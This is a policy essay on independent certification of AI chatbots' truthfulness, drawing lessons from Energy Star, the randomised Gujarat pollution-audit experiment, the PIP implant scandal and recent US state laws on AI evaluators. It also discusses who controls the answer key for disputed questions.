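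GAO's twenty absurd or dishonest applications showed that the programme was unlikely to catch manufacturers who lied, but not how many real products carried the label wrongly. Most manufacturers may have reported their figures honestly, although ABC News mentioned that two well-known brands had recently been caught selling refrigerators with a label they hadn't earned.

Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme responded by revising its standards and certification process. From 2011, a manufacturer needed test results from a laboratory recognised by the Environmental Protection Agency, and an independent certification body had to review them. Certification bodies also had to retest a sample of labelled products every year. Energy Star had relied largely on suppliers' declarations for 18 years before it added the laboratory, certifier and surveillance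 that the kettle's certification had from the start.

The owner of a truthfulness scheme could also submit fake applications, as GAO did. For example, it could invent an insurer whose chatbot gives false answers 5% of the time, apply for the mark, and see whether anyone objects. A proficiency test checks only the laboratory's measurements, but a fake application also checks whether the certifier reads the laboratory's report.

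### How people read a mark

The 2026 survey by TÜV-Verband suggests that Germans would welcome independent checks. The polling company Forsa questioned 1,009 people aged 16 or over, and 94% wanted compulsory independent tests of risky systems before use (Neiss, 2026, *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026*). Neiss also reports that 55% thought independent testing organisations the most likely to check AI safety reliably, while only 6% chose the manufacturers. Hesse adds that 73% considered voluntary certificates and seals important.

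TÜV companies sell such tests, so the association had an interest in these answers, and it is easy for respondents to say that a test is important. The survey also didn't measure whether people understand what a certificate covers, but one result suggests a likely misunderstanding. 91% of respondents wanted a new test after every major change or update, while the certificates with a stated duration in the table above last three years with an audit each year. Someone who expects a retest after every update will read too much into a ten-month-old certificate.

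Many people seem to judge a seal by its logo. Baymard, a company that studies online shopping, found that the two most trusted seals on websites came from makers of antivirus software, probably because people recognised the brands. It concluded that the average user cares about how secure a site seems rather than its technical security. If the same is true of AI, a familiar name such as TÜV would reassure customers about a chatbot's answers even if the auditors had looked only at data protection.

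Suppliers know that seals are persuasive. TrustedSite, which sells them, advertises with the words "Earn certifications. Display trust badges. Sell more." and says that its marks have increased some sites' sales or registrations by as much as 30%. That figure is the seller's best case, so it is poor evidence of the usual effect. However, Edelman cites independent research on price-comparison sites that found merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

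*Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) compares AI certificates with those for food, lifts and cars, which people expect to show that a product is good and safe. A passenger in a lift can rely on its certificate without reading it, because it covers the danger the passenger cares about. None of the AI certificates above gives the same assurance to a patient who asks an AI about an operation.

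### A pass, a grade or a rate

A pass mark is easy to understand, but a chatbot with a falsehood rate of 0.5% gets the same mark as one with 1.4%, and an insurer has little reason to improve a chatbot that has already passed. Edelman mentions a theoretical result that a certifier will generally prefer to reveal only whether quality is above some minimum, so certifiers may favor pass marks.

Grades would reward improvement. The scheme might give an A for a measured rate of up to 0.5%, a B for up to 1% and a C for up to 2%. European energy labels show that such grades are valuable, but by the time the EU revised the scale in 2021, so many appliances had reached the top classes that the label no longer distinguished them well.

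Grades also need more precise measurements than a pass does, because every boundary creates another close decision. Suppose a B allows a measured falsehood rate of at most 1%, and two chatbots have true rates of 0.9% and 1.1%. If each takes its own test of 2,000 independent answers, scored by a perfect judge, the better one will miss a B about 27% of the time, and the worse one will get a B or higher about 38% of the time. The worse chatbot will therefore get the better grade in roughly one case in ten. Guard bands at each boundary would make undeserved grades rarer, but more good chatbots would miss grades they deserve.

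The third possibility is to publish the rate itself. An insurer choosing between two chatbot suppliers could then compare them and take the uncertainty into account. Customers are in a different position, since they already have a policy and can't ask a competitor's chatbot about it. A grade would help them very little. They need to know when to check an answer, so the notice beside the chatbot could read:

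> An independent laboratory tested this assistant in November 2026. About 1 in 100 answers to routine questions was wrong, and about 6 in 100 answers about exclusions were wrong. Please confirm any answer about exclusions with our helpline before you decide on treatment.

The full report, one click away, would give the error bars, the version and the share of questions answered. An insurer's marketing department would much prefer a green tick, and the insurer might refuse to join a voluntary scheme that required the notice instead. A reasonable compromise is to allow the tick only next to the rates.

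### Whether customers would stop checking

TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* reports that only 53% of people who use AI trust its answers to be correct. The rest have some reason to check the answers, and a truthfulness mark might persuade them to stop checking. Whether this would do harm depends on whether the mark also makes the chatbot better.

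Suppose that customers check half of the answers from an unmarked chatbot and a tenth of the answers from a marked one. Suppose also that they check true and false answers at the same rate, and that checking a false answer always reveals the mistake.

| Situation | False answers | Answers checked | False answers that customers believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor chatbot, no mark | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
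| The same chatbot, improved to earn the mark | 1.5% | 10% | 1.35% |
| Good chatbot, no mark | 1.5% | 50% | 0.75% |
| The same good chatbot, with a mark | 1.5% | 10% | 1.35% |

With the mark, the first insurer's customers are slightly better off and spend much less time on the phone. The second insurer's customers believe almost twice as many false answers as before, although the mark is accurate and the chatbot hasn't changed.

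These checking rates are invented, but an insurer could measure the real ones. Edelman points out that a website can show its seal to some visitors at random and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Companies do this to test whether a seal increases sales. The insurer could use the same method to test whether customers who see the mark are less likely to open the policy clause or call the helpline. The scheme could require this experiment as a condition of displaying the mark.

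A notice with separate rates might reduce the harm, because customers could see which answers to check. Questions about exclusions make up 10% of the chatbot's questions but account for 0.6 of the 1.5 percentage points of false answers. If customers checked all the answers about exclusions and no others, they would still be checking a tenth of all answers, but the false answers they believed would fall from 1.35% to 0.9% of all answers.

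## Who checks the certifiers, who pays them and who decides what is true

An insurer that wants a certification mark for its chatbot would normally choose a certification body, pay its fee and decide the following year whether to hire it again. Accreditation assessors look for threats to a certifier's impartiality, but the certifier still knows that a client who is refused the mark may go elsewhere.

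A certifier can give in to this pressure without lying. Suppose the guard band allows 29 false answers in 2,000 and the laboratory finds 33, but a specialist considers six of those marks doubtful. If the specialist decides all six in the insurer's favour, the count falls to 27 and the chatbot passes, and each decision may still be defensible.

Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which did not reflect the risk of the underlying mortgages. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their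 ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The comparison is suggestive, but Duflo and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is much stronger evidence.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules had several safeguards that resemble accreditation: every audit team needed certain qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

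Duflo and colleagues divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, 240 factories carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
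4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

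Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the researchers found that these firms reported more truthfully when the fund paid them than when the factory did. Their qualifications were the same in both cases, so accreditation assessors who examined their competence would have had no reason to expect the difference.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if assignment weren't random. A fixed fee has to be high enough to pay for the work. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, a far stronger threat than the loss of a voluntary mark, so insurers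 might respond less than the factories did. The regulator later made random assignment part of its rules.

The chatbot's scheme could copy most of this. Every insurer would pay the scheme a fixed fee, the scheme would assign it a laboratory at random, and a second laboratory would re-mark the stored answers for one chatbot in five. An insurer with a mediocre chatbot could no longer choose the laboratory whose results always come out 0.4 points too low. Because stored answers don't change, repeat checks would also be more conclusive than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions could change in the days between two readings.

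Random assignment also makes the repeat checks a stronger deterrent. If a lenient verdict would earn a laboratory $50,000 in future business, and it has a one in five chance of being caught, then getting caught must cost it more than $250,000 to deter it. An insurer that can't choose its laboratory can't reward leniency with future business, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

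The repeat visits in Gujarat were unannounced. The scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, shows why that matters. European law required PIP to have a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland.

For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

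TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess the implants' design file and PIP's quality system, and to visit regularly to check that PIP was following that system. The law allowed unannounced visits, but TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors didn't test implants or go through PIP's purchase records. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

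In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Schmitt's case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, Germany's highest civil court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable. French courts contradicted one another for years before the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

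European law has since become stricter. The medical device regulation that took effect in 2021 requires notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and to test samples from production. Experts from the European Commission and other countries now help national authorities assess the notified bodies.

PIP's fraud resembles giving the laboratory a better chatbot than the one customers use. TÜV Rheinland was designated by a government and may have done everything the law required. The chatbot's certification scheme should therefore explicitly give the certifier the right to sample live answers without notice and to see the insurer's invoices from the AI developer, which would show whether the insurer had switched to a cheaper model.

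### Checking the checkers

Accreditation adds another layer of checking, but accreditation bodies also charge fees to the organisations they assess. The European Union deals with this by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit and may not compete with the others. Certifiers there compete for clients but can't shop around for a lenient accreditor. The United States has several accreditation bodies, so a laboratory can choose between them. The bodies evaluate one another, which gives some protection against their lowering standards to attract clients, but those that want their own certificates recognised abroad may hesitate to expel a member.

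Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, propose that companies should not choose their own evaluators. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separately governed administrator would assign evaluators by rotation or competitive selection. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would receive fees for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. They couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate. An oversight body would re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints.

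This is close to the Gujarat design, except that it doesn't tie pay to accuracy. Poor work would instead count against an evaluator in future assignments. Evaluators would still want to please the administrator, but the administrator would have no product to sell.

The precedents are less complete than they look. Kalkar and colleagues cite the American board that oversees company auditors, which is funded by fees that companies must pay by law. But those fees fund the board, and companies still hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, and that Congress didn't adopt the idea. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding money to the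 trust.

Liability penalises a certifier after a bad certificate has led to harm. It also depends on victims knowing they have been harmed, and a patient who believes a chatbot's false answer usually doesn't know, unlike a woman whose implant ruptures. Liability therefore seems a weaker deterrent than repeat checks for a truthfulness certificate.

### What the law requires of AI evaluators

California enacted two laws on independent AI evaluators on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", evaluators with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring one is voluntary. An evaluator may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rule would forbid the crudest deals in Gujarat,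 where a factory could make payment conditional on the report, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

An earlier version of the bill gave certificates much more legal force. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified AI model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant to such a case but not conclusive. The change seems wise, since the presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

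The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards, but that ban was dropped. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls needed to comply with state law, so a laboratory that measured falsehoods for a voluntary mark would probably not have to register.

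Illinois went further with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027. The act requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

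The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. This is closer to a management-system audit than to a test of the model. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless a statement was reasonable and in good faith, but it sets no standard of truthfulness for the model's answers.

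Connecticut's voluntary pilot is meant to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), and starts on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an audit firm. A later law, signed on 2 June 2026 according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), replaced the original provisions with similar ones. The state may approve up to five evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues add that companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

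In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire evaluators licensed by the federal government, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, would also have the government license and oversee evaluators, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee in July.

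| Measure | Status | Does anyone have to undergo an evaluation? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | No | Risks of AI systems and models |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Auditors' conduct and independence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yes, the largest developers, every year from 2028 | Catastrophic risk |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted | No | Compliance with AI and privacy laws |
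| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Large developers would | Catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Very large developers would, every six months | Catastrophic risk |

None of these measures has limiting false answers as a stated aim. An evaluator designated in California could presumably assess the risk of false answers about insurance, but the insurer could decline to hire one.

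Most of these measures license, register or designate evaluators, which is the remedy closest to accreditation. California and Illinois also ban fees that depend on the result, but both let the client choose its evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues report that the discussion draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would help an honest evaluator whose client sues over a bad result, but it would also prevent victims from suing an evaluator as negligent as the Paris court found TÜV Rheinland to be.

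### Whether checks should be compulsory

The British government wants a market for AI assurance to develop before it considers making assurance compulsory. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British market and estimates that the market added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assurers make up only a small part of that market. The roadmap's first steps include a fund for new assurance methods and a group of experts to work on a code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need.

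In September 2026, TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests of the most powerful models before release, by public authorities or by independent testers with a public mandate. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, its joint paper with the TÜV companies' AI laboratory, also demands binding international rules. TÜV companies would be obvious candidates to do the testing. A "public mandate" could mean that an authority assigns the tester, which would resemble the reformed system in Gujarat, or that it only approves testers and developers hire whichever they like, which would resemble the system that failed with PIP.

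Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory evaluation only for uses that are risky enough. For example, they would require it for a model used to screen job applicants, but perhaps not for the same model used to draft emails. By that standard, it could plausibly be required for a chatbot that patients use to check what treatment their insurance covers.

One argument against compulsory audits is that AI auditing is still developing and audits are costly. An analysis by the California Assembly attributes this concern to the Business Software Alliance, a software industry group. The Business Software Alliance (2025) later opposed AB 1405 outright, although the bill regulates auditors and doesn't force anyone to hire one. Oversight also costs the state money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimates the cost of an earlier version of the register at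 $5 million to $10 million a year.

Companies also worry about what an audit might reveal. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, warns that audit reports may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. Providing such evidence is partly the point of an audit, but the prospect could also lead companies to prefer auditors who write very little down.

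The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends licensing private evaluators, instead of paying the government to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. Competing evaluators may well invent better tests, but competition also rewards lenient evaluators unless somebody checks their results, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

Making truthfulness certification compulsory looks premature. Nobody knows how much laboratories would disagree about the same chatbot, and small companies would pay far more per customer. Specialists would need about 760 hours to write 2,000 new questions and check a year of weekly samples. At $100 an hour, that comes to $76,000, or about 8 cents per customer for an insurer with a million customers and $7.60 for one with 10,000. A sliding scale of fees would help small insurers.

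However, a voluntary scheme can protect against conflicts of interest without a law, by making the fixed fee, the randomly assigned laboratory and the repeat checks conditions of joining. Insurers that dislike these conditions may set up a less strict scheme with a similar mark, which would be a stronger argument for legislation than any available today.

### The answer key as a ruling

Even a certifier with no financial interest in the result has to decide which answers are true. People rarely dispute a thermometer reading in a kettle test, but they disagree about some of the questions a chatbot test can include. If the certifier chooses one answer to a disputed question, the test rewards every certified chatbot for repeating it.

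A certification scheme can take sides in a dispute even when it tests answers about an insurance policy. Suppose a policy excludes experimental treatments and doctors disagree about whether a new cancer drug is still experimental. If the answer key treats "not covered" as correct, the scheme has sided with the insurer against the patient before any court has heard the case. The problem is much greater for a general assistant, which people also ask about vaccines, elections and wars.

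A strict error limit gives great power to whoever controls the answer key. With a 2% limit, anyone who can dictate the answers to 3% of the questions can make an otherwise perfect chatbot fail unless it repeats those answers. The other 97% of the key can be correct, which would make the interference harder to notice.

Rules about financial conflicts of interest don't address political bias. Evaluators who own shares in a company can stand aside, but everyone has political opinions. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that the small pool of AI evaluators shares friends and ways of thinking with developers' staff, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". They want value judgements stated openly and factual findings open to challenge, but leave how to detect political bias in evaluators to further research.

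### "Truth-seeking" models for the US government

The United States already has a truthfulness requirement for some AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

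Much of the first principle resembles Evans and colleagues' proposal, but the order does not provide for evaluators like theirs. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office directed agencies to write the principles into contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, such as a description of the model, its acceptable-use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance set no falsehood rate, answer key or independent test, so the agency that buys the model judges whether it complies. Under the order, a supplier that loses its contract for breaking the principles may have to pay for shutting the system down.

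Critics object mainly to who decides what is true. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with ideological distortion, yet researchers study both with data. An official applying the order could judge a model biased for summarising this research accurately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the policy would discourage developers from reducing racial and gender bias and would not make models more accurate. Because the rules are vague but the penalty is clear, developers may also avoid whole subjects to protect their contracts.

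The order is defensible because a government may choose what it buys, the order doesn't cover private sales, and suppliers can meet much of it through disclosure. It also responded to a real failure, an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. But most large developers sell the same models to the government and the public, so a condition of government purchase can also affect the answers the public gets. Another administration could keep the words "truth-seeking" and replace the list of suspect concepts with its own. With a fixed, published test, people could at least see what had changed.

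### Competing standards, appeals and settled questions

Evans and colleagues expected that governments or interest groups might try to capture a truthfulness standard, and discussed several protections. One is competing certifiers, so that no single organisation decides what is true. If one certifier's answers about vaccines became absurd, developers and users could move to another.

But competition corrupted the audits in Gujarat. A developer could choose the certifier that agreed with its model, and the public could end up with one mark for each political party. The scheme can avoid some of this by separating the standard from the measurement. Several organisations could publish rival standards, each with its own rules for resolving disputes. A developer could choose among the standards but not the laboratories that applied them, so it could not pick a lenient tester. Users would see whose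 standard a chatbot had met.

Opt-in standards are a second protection, since a developer that rejects a standard can go without the mark. This works only while developers can do so without losing too much business. The executive order is voluntary in the sense that no company has to sell to the government, but few large developers would want to lose such a customer. If app stores or hospitals began to require a truthfulness mark, it would become compulsory in practice without any legislature debating it.

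Appeals help correct honest mistakes, provided the laboratory also re-examines answers nobody has contested. They are less useful against capture, because whoever controls the answer key may also appoint the appeal panel. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to an evaluator that took no part in the original work and keep unresolved disputes visible in the record. For the cancer drug, the record could state that two of five specialists considered it covered, which a patient might find more useful than the ruling.

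The remaining protection, which seems the most practical for a certificate, is to test only settled questions. The scheme needs a rule for what counts as settled, because leaving a question out is also a decision. It could treat disputed facts like ambiguous policy clauses and drop the questions on which independent specialists disagree. This is better than dropping every publicly controversial question, which would let anyone remove an awkward one by making a fuss about it. The scheme should publish the dropped questions and their share of the total, so that outsiders can see whether a whole subject has disappeared.

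Specialists sometimes agree and are wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so a system that correctly identified bacteria as a cause would have lost marks. Allowing a chatbot to report the usual view and then give reasons to doubt it reduces this danger. The danger is smaller in insurance because the contract decides most answers. But patients often have the most to lose on questions that specialists can't agree on, such as whether a new cancer drug is experimental. The certificate would have to state that the chatbot had not been tested on these questions, and the chatbot should pass them to a person.
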